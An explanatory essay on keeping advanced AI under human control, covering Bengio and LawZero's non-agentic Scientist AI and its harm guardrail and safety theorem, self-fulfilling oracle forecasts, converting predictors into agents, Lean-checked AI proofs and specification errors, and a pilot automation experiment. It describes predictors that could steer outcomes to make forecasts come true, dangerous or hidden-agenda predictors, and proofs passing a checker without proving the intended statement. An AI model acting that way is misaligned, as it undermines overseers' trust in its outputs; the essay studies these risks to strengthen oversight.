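Suppose y is "the plan keeps the voltage within limits" and the Explainer proposes the intermediate statement "the reactors at the northern substation are in service". In this invented example, the Predictor assigns the intermediate statement a probability of 0.9. It assigns y a probability of 0.99 if the reactors are in service and 0.5 if they are not. The overall probability of y is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941. In practice the system would average over several sets of statements. It can also show the statements to the operator, who might check the control panel, find that the reactors are out, and lower the probability to 0.5.

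Training penalises the Predictor when its probabilities are inconsistent with each other, so its direct and averaged answers should agree. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that current language models receive no such training. Earlier studies found that language models' probabilities broke simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. If the evidence supported only a 0.6 chance that the reactors were in service, the right answer would be 0.794, and 0.941 would be consistent but wrong.

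The third stage filters answers before release. Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm, H, if people receive the answer and if they receive none. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by a set amount, α, or more, the guardrail withholds it. For example, raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.70.

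People have to define H. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think a rougher one is enough for a guardrail. The rule also assumes that giving no answer is the safe choice, and they say that situations where not answering carries its own risk need a separate analysis. The grid operator is in such a situation, because the line stays overloaded while the system withholds its answer.

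### What "honest" means

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Calibrated means that its probabilities match how often things happen, so about 97% of the statements it rates at 0.97 are true. Non-strategic means that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models it can represent, not on the effects those answers would have. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares this lack of preference to gravity, which pulls an apple down regardless of who is asleep under the tree. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because its data may be poor or its computing power too limited.

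To get such a Predictor, developers must never reward, penalise or select it for the consequences of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be proved right. A Predictor cannot improve its training score this way, because the dataset is fixed before training starts. If developers later record what happened after people read its answers, they may use those records only to train a later version. Scoring the counterfactual oracle only on answers that nobody read had the same aim.

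Bengio and colleagues also state this requirement formally, as consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two possible futures are interchangeable under the prior, swapping them must not change training. Their example is a number that moves up or down one step at a time, partly under the influence of published predictions. A Predictor that treats up and down symmetrically cannot steer the number to +5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they do not analyse.

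### The safety theorem

Training a neural network involves chance, so it could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident even if nothing in the training rewarded dangerous behavior. The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never giving any answers. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training scores, and prove that

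ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous after t steps of training. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. If at most one in a billion random Predictors were dangerous in any band, and training could multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

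The proof takes a few lines. No band can have a dangerous fraction above C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands cannot exceed it either. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are both small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause widespread harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

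If the errors are not independent, the fraction could be far larger. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand wrongly treats growing emotional dependence as harmless, and that this one mistake causes all 10,000 errors. The fraction is then at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misreading would usually conflict with other things the Predictor has learned, so training would penalise it. This is plausible for well-documented subjects, but less so where the data contain little that could expose the mistake.

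The whole safety case relies on several other assumptions:

- The training score has a single best solution, which is the Bayesian posterior.
- No part of training depends on the consequences of the Predictor's answers.
- The prior and the data are neutral, and nobody has chosen the data to steer the result.
- The guardrail would be good enough if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. This is not automatic, because many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to serious harm.
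- The scaffold makes its choices by explicit rules that people have audited.

The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It also excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as long as they are neither deceptive nor coordinated. This last exclusion probably matters most to the grid operator, since one incorrect probability of 0.97 for a switching plan could cause a blackout, and the theorem does not limit how often such mistakes happen.

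The safety paper reports no experiment on a working Scientist AI, and LawZero's list of its research included none as of late November 2026. The list does include an experiment in which ordinary language models detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as resting on assumptions that experiments should test. One proposed test is to search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

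### When several answers would each come true

As in the bank-run example, several forecasts may each make themselves true. The scaffold looks for a fixed point, a forecast that the Predictor would still give after that forecast is published. If there are several, the scaffold chooses one by an explicit rule, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm.

Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the oracle should not have this choice, because a capable system could learn to bend the rule towards outcomes it favours. In his example, the founder of a startup asks how likely it is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that answer correct, although 0.8 is precarious. An oracle that picks one of the three makes a decision about her company that she did not ask it to make.

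Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities, C. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the oracle announces C. Readers might take only part of the set seriously, so he requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

In words, the set contains every probability that could result from people acting on some part of it, and nothing else. Several sets may satisfy this condition, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered sets, guarantees that there is a smallest one, which the oracle reports. To calculate it, the oracle starts with the probability of success if it gives no answer, adds the probabilities that would result from announcing that one, and repeats the process with the enlarged set. This may take infinitely many steps, so Heitzig also gives approximations that finish.

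The smallest set does not always include every answer that would make itself true. Suppose the startup's chance of success is 0.3 if the oracle stays silent. Announcing 0.3 puts off some investors, announcing the resulting lower figure puts off more, and the chance eventually settles at 0.1. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the interval version of the method then answers "0.1 to 0.3", which leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig therefore offers a variant that must contain the probability if the oracle stays silent and every single-number answer that would make itself true. As an interval, it would have to cover at least 0.1 to 0.9.

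That is a poor forecast, but the founder can learn from it that her prospects depend heavily on what people expect, and it leaves the choice with her. The problem is likely to be much smaller for the grid operator, because if the question already specifies the plan, publishing the probability has little effect on how hot the lines get. When an answer has no effect on the outcome, Heitzig's set shrinks to a single number.

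### Approximation error, cost and timing

No computer can calculate the exact Bayesian posterior for questions about the real world, so the Predictor can only approximate it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to mapping every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. Explorers in that position can guess where to look but can never be sure they have found every peak. Similarly, a system that has missed the right theory may give a confident wrong answer.

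Their reply is to estimate the error and leave a margin. If the highest acceptable risk is 1% and the Predictor's error is at most 0.4 percentage points, the guardrail should accept only actions that the Predictor rates below 0.6%. More computing power would shrink the error. They also argue that approximation errors do not by themselves give the system a goal. This seems to answer the worry about hidden agendas well, but it does not help an operator who gets a wrong number. The error estimate could also fail for the same reason if the system has missed an important theory. In the 2026 paper, they accept that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions, much as an established scientific theory can fail when experiments reach new conditions.

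Objections about cost and timing are harder to answer. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter. LawZero says it had raised about $35 million, but a model on the scale of the leading companies' would need billions. Bengio replied that the design can reuse most existing techniques and data, and that the stakes are high enough to justify trying it without any guarantee. Wiblin also doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable than ordinary AI, because if it were, the companies would be investing in it. Bengio thought they were too absorbed in short-term competition to consider a different approach, and noted that he had not yet published the mathematics.

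The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's more immediate goal is a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. The 2025 plan was to build the first version by fine-tuning an existing model. But the 2026 safety case would not cover such a guardrail, because it requires a Predictor that does not start from a pre-trained language model. The version of Scientist AI that operators are likely to get first therefore has the weakest guarantee. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its short-term steps offer less assurance.

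### Turning the predictor into an agent

A good Predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. A simple program could query the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, feed the result back and repeat. Bengio and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and proposed laws and treaties, as well as using a second copy of the Predictor to block dangerous questions and answers. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents.

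Bengio told Wiblin that the next step after the guardrail is to build an agent. It would choose actions by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes that similar mathematics can show the agent is safe, but the 2026 safety case does not cover it. LawZero argues that this approach would put the agent's goals in program code that people can read and audit, whereas an ordinary AI agent may have goals hidden in its neural network.

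Even with a readable goal, searching for the best-scoring action can make the Predictor's mistakes more harmful. Suppose it badly overrates one switching action in a thousand. An operator who asks about a single action will rarely encounter such a mistake, but a program that scores all 72,958 actions on Dorfer and colleagues' test grid will encounter about 73, and may well choose one of them because it picks the highest score. The 2025 paper describes this problem in overconfident models, where a search finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. The problem should be smaller for a Predictor that expresses its uncertainty properly. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding Scientist AI with independent checks and operational controls, which could catch some of the remaining errors.

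### What a probability gives an operator who cannot follow the reasoning

An operator who doesn't understand a plan can still make a good decision about it from a calibrated probability that it will work. Suppose that refusing the plan means paying power stations €200,000 to change their output, while a failed plan would cost €5 million. If the plan has a 97% chance of working, the expected loss from accepting it is 3% of €5 million, or €150,000. Accepting is cheaper than refusing whenever the probability is above 96%. An operator who is worried about a hospital on the affected line can assign a higher cost to failure and therefore require a higher probability. That concern then affects whether the operator accepts the plan, though it doesn't change the plan itself.

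To help people choose between plans, a system's probabilities must be calibrated and must also tend to be higher for good plans than for bad ones. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 plans were bad. A system that gave every plan a 95% chance of being good would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone tell the good plans from the bad ones.

The calibration must also hold for the kind of plan the operator is looking at. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 plans a 97% chance of working. Of these, 900 are familiar types that engineers can check in a simulator, and 99% of them work. The other 100 are new types that nobody can check, and only 79% of them work. That makes 891 + 79 = 970 working plans, so the system is perfectly calibrated overall. Judging by the plans they can check, the engineers would even think it too cautious. But an operator who accepts one of the new plans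 faces a 21% chance of failure, seven times the stated 3%, and an expected loss of €1.05 million.

Small risks are hard to verify even where checking is possible. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Predictor's accuracy to carry over to cases that people cannot check: the same causal laws govern familiar and unfamiliar events, and the Predictor uses the same language for both. They treat these as assumptions and suggest testing the Predictor in fields where its training data contained mostly claims and few established facts. Good results would be real evidence, but researchers could score the test only on questions whose answers they knew, which excludes the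 cases that nobody can check.

The Explainer's intermediate statements may help more in a control room. If the 97% depends mainly on whether certain reactors are in service, the operator can phone the substation to check. But if it depends on how dozens of automatic controllers will interact in a situation that has never occurred, the operator has little choice but to trust the number or refuse the plan.

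## Checking a solution without understanding it

If a plan comes with a certificate, an operator who cannot follow the plan may still be able to check it without trusting anyone's estimate of how likely it is to work. A certificate is extra information that lets someone check a solution without knowing how it was found.

Suppose a computer has to choose two numbers, x and y, neither of them negative, that make 3x + 2y as large as possible. There are two limits:

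x + y ≤ 4

x ≤ 2

The computer proposes x = 2 and y = 2, which scores 6 + 4 = 10. Anyone can see that this answer respects both limits. It is harder to see that nothing scores higher, because there are infinitely many other answers. The computer therefore also supplies two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Multiplying each limit by its number and adding the results gives

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 2

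which simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 10. Every answer within the limits obeys this inequality, so none can score more than 10, and (2, 2) is the best. The reader has now verified the optimum without knowing whether the computer found it by a clever method, by trial and error or by luck.

The check does not depend on the computer's motives either. If the computer had proposed (1, 3), which scores 9, no multipliers could have shown that 9 was the maximum, because (2, 2) scores 10. This problem is a linear program, and the strong duality theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear program has a best answer. The multipliers also help a little with modification. The first is 2, so raising the first limit from 4 to 5 raises the best score by 2, to 12.

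Switching plans are harder to check this way. Each breaker is either open or closed, and with yes-or-no choices the multipliers often prove only a rough bound. Proving that no cheaper plan exists may take about as long as finding the cheapest one. But even a rough bound limits how much an operator can overpay. If a program proves that every workable plan costs at least €190,000, an operator who accepts one costing €200,000 overpays by at most €10,000.

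### How a proof checker works

In mathematics, the theorem is the specification, which states what a solution must achieve, and the proof is the certificate. Ordinary proofs skip steps that an expert reader can fill in. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people use a computer. The program most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

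Lean treats a proof as an object built from parts. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks whether the parts fit together according to fixed rules. A person or an AI may use any method to find the proof, because the kernel checks only the finished object.

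People therefore need to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the proof, because the kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what its author meant. Many definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems written by more than 700 people.

A proof could also pass Lean's check without proving the desired result, for example by adding that result as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The tool Comparator guards against this. According to its instructions on Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, one file specifies the statement to be proved, a second contains the proof, and a third lists the axioms the proof may use. Comparator can also run a second kernel as a cross-check. This is a sensible precaution, since Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*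 (2026) describes a bug, now patched, that let Lean display a false proof as checked.

### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI systems began writing much larger formal proofs in days.

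Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to fix. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote a version for the proof checker Lean in 11 days, following a simplified form of Wiles's argument. The proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans guided the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents which part to do next. A comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one already in Mathlib, so a reader who trusts Mathlib needs to read almost nothing to check the result.

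Running the check was harder. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led a community effort to formalise the same theorem, describes his attempt in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. His own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone without such a machine has to trust someone else's report that the kernel accepted the proof.

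Mathematicians had understood Wiles's argument for three decades, but the proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 were new. The theorem concerns two formulas for square tables of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a table of any size, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent.

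Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of an n × n table by additions and multiplications takes at least

2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

steps for large n, where c is a positive constant, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n) if the logarithm is to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, the number of steps eventually exceeds every polynomial.

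*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered this proof and wrote both a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). When Anthropic's paper appeared, Lean had checked every step, but no human mathematician had.

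The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He said he understood little of the techniques so far, but he accepted the theorem, noting that Lean certifies a proof well beyond what a journal would normally demand. He also raised his confidence from 95% to 96% in P ≠ NP, the related conjecture that, roughly, some problems are not quick to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. Aaronson had evaluated the result well enough to draw conclusions from it before he understood why it was true.

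The largest of the three projects was about groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification lists them all. The original proof that the list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version about 43.1 million lines long.

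The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints or mistakes in tables, but Axiom singled out 34 significant departures from the published record. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which was true but had a wrong proof (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem another way. So expert understanding had been a less reliable check than the kernel, at least for arguments of this length.

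### Proved but not yet understood

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is the most extreme case of checking a solution without understanding it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 as millions of lines of Lean, with no paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced their "full confidence" in the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages.

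Some people think that such a result lacks the most important part of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. This is a strong objection about the purpose of mathematics, but it does not bear on whether the check worked, so someone could agree with it and still rely on the Riemann hypothesis being true.

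Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not studied the proofs and convinced himself (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). That seems right for anyone who has not run the check. But mathematicians relied on authority long before AI. Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding several famous results by human authors and trusted the authors and whoever else had read the papers (Computational Complexity, *Reading Messy Proofs*, 2026). A check that anyone with a large enough computer can rerun is probably a better authority than an unknown number of careful readers.

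Fortnow also recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 working through a messy handwritten proof, until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

A mathematician can use a theorem without this kind of understanding, by citing it as a step in another proof. Changing the theorem is harder, for example to make it hold under slightly weaker conditions. The mathematician can edit the Lean code and run the kernel again, but the kernel will show only which steps fail, not how to repair them. Similarly, if a grid operator deletes the odd-looking detour from a switching plan, a simulator can show where the new plan fails but not how to repair it.

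People can check a solution first and understand it later. Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an AI proof of a problem that he had partly solved in 2016. He presumed that the proof was correct, partly because it came with Lean code, and expected to need some time to digest it. By November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, was describing a race to simplify AI proofs. Aaronson gives an example in which researchers did this before publication. An AI generated the main ideas for a faster method of finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, and Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song carefully verified the argument, then simplified it. Anthropic thinks that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow.

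### Errors in the specification

Once a kernel checks the proof, the remaining mistakes are mostly in the statement, and so is most of the human control. A toy example shows how a correct proof can be worthless. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers, so by convention subtraction stops at zero, and 50 − 80 = 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a grid never runs short of power, records supply and demand as natural numbers, and defines a shortage as

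supply − demand < 0

Suppose an engineer uses natural numbers and defines a shortage as "supply - demand < 0". Lean will accept a proof that no shortage can ever occur. The proof is valid because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives zero whenever the result would be negative. But it is useless, because a grid with a supply of 50 and a demand of 80 counts as having no shortage. The engineer should have written "supply < demand".

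Jason Rute gave a similar example in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users. Someone who needs the fact that one half is less than one might write "1/2 < 1". If Lean interprets these as natural numbers, division rounds down and 1/2 equals 0, so the proof only shows that 0 is less than 1. Rute pointed out that the mistake would become apparent when the result didn't help in later steps. This works for an intermediate result but not for the final theorem, because no later steps use it.

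Other mistakes are easier to catch because they make the statement false. Buzzard's post on Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and no proof of it will pass the kernel. So a failed proof can reveal that a statement is too strong, but a proof of a statement that is too weak passes without warning.

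OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code, and finds that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong for about 13% of these results. Human authors make such mistakes too. Some of the errors that Axiom found in the published classification were missing hypotheses, which are conditions that a theorem needs but the paper left out.

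Reading the statement can itself be a large job. The classification's final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to no general family. An AI wrote the library containing these definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no simple group is missing from the list, because if a faulty definition had left one out, the claim that the list was complete would be false and could not be proved. It is weaker evidence that the list is not too long, because a list with extra entries could still include every simple group.

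A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to check whether the statements match the original papers.

People can test a definition on cases where they already know the answer, without reading all the code that uses it. Entering a supply of 50 and a demand of 80 exposes the faulty definition of a shortage. Two people can also write the statement separately and compare their versions. Neither method guarantees that the statement is right, but both are far easier than reading 43 million lines.

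### Solutions without a complete specification

In the optimisation example, suppose x and y are the outputs of two power stations in hundreds of megawatts, and 3x + 2y is the money saved by running them. A hospital depends on the second station producing at least 300 megawatts (y ≥ 3), but nobody included this requirement in the problem. The answer (2, 2) still has a valid certificate but leaves the hospital short of power.

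An operator who knows about the hospital can add the limit y ≥ 3. The best answer is then (1, 3), which scores 9, and it has a certificate of its own:

3x + 2y = 3(x + y) − y ≤ 12 − 3 = 9

The operator can now see that protecting the hospital reduces savings by one unit. But this works only if the operator knows about the hospital and has permission to change the limits.

A theorem can be specified completely because a mathematician cares whether exactly that statement is true, but nobody can list everything that might make a grid plan bad, as the rise in voltage before the Iberian blackout showed. Even with a longer list, the certificate would apply only to a model of the grid.

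Checking plans against an incomplete specification can still remove most of the bad ones. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 plans are bad, and that 40 of these break a written limit while the other 10 satisfy every limit but have a fault nobody thought to write down. A perfect checker rejects the 40 and accepts 960 plans, of which about 1% are bad, compared with 2.3% for the competent reviewer in the earlier example. But the checker cannot distinguish the 10 remaining bad plans from the 950 good ones. Having a person review the accepted plans helps only if that person looks for faults the specification left out, because checking the same limits again will not find them.

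Medical treatment is harder to specify. A computer could certify that a dose is below the toxic level and that the drug has no listed interaction with the patient's other medicines, but it could not rule out an interaction that nobody has discovered. The patient may also prefer fewer side effects to a longer life but realise this only on hearing what the treatment involves, after the computer has optimised for survival.

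With public policy, people often disagree about the goal itself. Suppose a computer proves that, in some economic model, a certain tax gives the highest possible average income. Someone who cares most about the poorest households could check every line of the proof, find no mistake, and still have good reason to reject the tax.

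## Experiments comparing a computer that proposes a plan with one that assesses the operator's plan

A checker tests a plan against written requirements, so a person has to notice anything those requirements leave out. People may notice less when a computer gives them a plan than when they make it themselves. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, using 30 airline pilots and a program for re-routing aircraft. In one case, the program's suggestion was poor. The experiment is old but directly relevant to the question-only proposal, because one version of the program searched for a route only when the pilot asked.

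### Three versions of a flight-planning program

Flight crews rarely fly a plan exactly as filed. If a storm drifts across the route, an airport closes or a passenger falls ill, someone has to pick a new route that is safe and doesn't waste much time or fuel. The program showed the planned route on a map, with either the current weather or a forecast for one hour ahead. It could display up to four routes, with the arrival time and remaining fuel for each.

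The three versions differed in who came up with the new route:

- In the drawing version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and timing. It never proposed a route.
- The asking version added a search. The pilot could set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the computer returned the shortest route within them.
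- The automatic version had both of those tools, but it also displayed a route unasked at the start of each case. It assumed that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no precipitation at all.

None of the versions could fly the aircraft, so all three met the restriction on action. The asking version also met the restriction on initiative, which makes it the closest of the three to an oracle. The drawing version was even more restricted, because it could answer questions only about routes the pilot had drawn.

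Ten pilots, assigned at random, used each version. All 30 were men from eight major airlines, and they had flown commercial aircraft for an average of 9,300 hours. After about an hour and a half of training, they worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

### What the pilots chose

The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who made each choice.

| Case | Choice | Drawing | Asking | Automatic |
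| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | The computer's route, a reasonable one | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | The faster, northern side of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's eastern route, a poor one | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | The northern side, slightly faster but less cautious | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first case, thunderstorms too tall to fly over blocked the way to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went round the north side. Nearly everyone who could get a route from the computer flew it, whether or not they had to ask for it. Six of the ten pilots in the drawing version chose a route that stayed farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues consider all these routes reasonable. Six of the ten drawing pilots worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one in ten in each of the other groups.

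The computer's help led to better route choices in the second case. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern side had headwinds. Four of the ten drawing pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. Even fewer pilots in the asking group looked at the winds, only three of ten, yet nine of the ten went north. Presumably most of them got the better route because the computer supplied it.

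The researchers chose the third case because the computer would do badly in it. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the program treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot asked for the smoothest possible flight by setting the limits to no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer returned the more dangerous route, an eastern one between two severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer returned a western route, which was the better choice.

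One pilot using the drawing version took the eastern route, as did three using the asking version and four using the automatic version. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is right, but the difference is only three pilots, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. If the drawing and automatic versions were equally good, a gap at least this large between two groups of ten would appear about 30% of the time. The differences in the first two cases are stronger evidence, because the tests put the probability of such results by chance below 0.4% in the first and below 4.4% in the second.

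Pilots who avoided the eastern route could still plan poorly. One drawing pilot went east around the entire storm, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others each made six attempts before settling on a route.

The fourth case had no clearly right answer. A single storm near Dallas was moving slowly northeast. The northern route saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel, but pilots usually try to pass upwind of a storm, which here meant going south. Ten of the 30 accepted the extra time and fuel for a wider margin of safety. Layton and colleagues conclude that a planning program should always let people build their own alternatives, because pilots weigh such risks differently and nobody can say objectively who is right.

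### Why pilots who examined alternatives still chose badly

Layton and colleagues looked for more specific causes of the third case in what the pilots did and said, because they considered the obvious explanation, overreliance, too shallow to help anyone design a better program.

In the first case, pilots drawing a route had to decide, partway round the storm, whether to turn towards the destination or keep going east for longer. They zoomed in to choose, saw how close the earlier turn came to the forecast storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots with a search tool, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and concluded that it was fine. They never had to choose that leg, so they had no particular reason to look closely at it.

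Nothing on the screen told the drawing pilots to consider uncertainty. Having to pick the next point led them to do so. The researchers had predicted in general that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not realise that this would affect the first case until they saw the results.

The pilots who took the poor route in the third case had considered alternatives first. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on different sides of the weather in detail, compared with five in the drawing group and three in the asking group. Several pilots in the automatic group saw the computer's eastern route, produced a western one and rejected it because they found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. They then returned to the eastern route because they had no other candidate, although they had not examined it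 as closely as the western one.

One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. So did the drawing pilot who had ended up on the eastern route without a suggestion from the computer. Drawing leg by leg had helped in the first case, but here it led to a worse choice, because he picked each leg to avoid the nearest storm and never compared the two sides as a whole.

In the third case, the pilots in the automatic group examined the most alternatives, but they also chose the poor route most often. An airline that judged vigilance from activity logs would have wrongly concluded that these pilots were the most vigilant.

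The results are discouraging for the question-only proposal. The asking pilots accepted the computer's route as often as the automatic pilots in the first case and nearly as often in the third, whereas they should have behaved like the drawing pilots if having to ask protected people's judgment. In the third case they also tended to look at less information than either of the other groups, although the difference was not statistically significant. Limiting the computer to assessing the pilots' own routes changed behaviour more than requiring pilots to ask for one.

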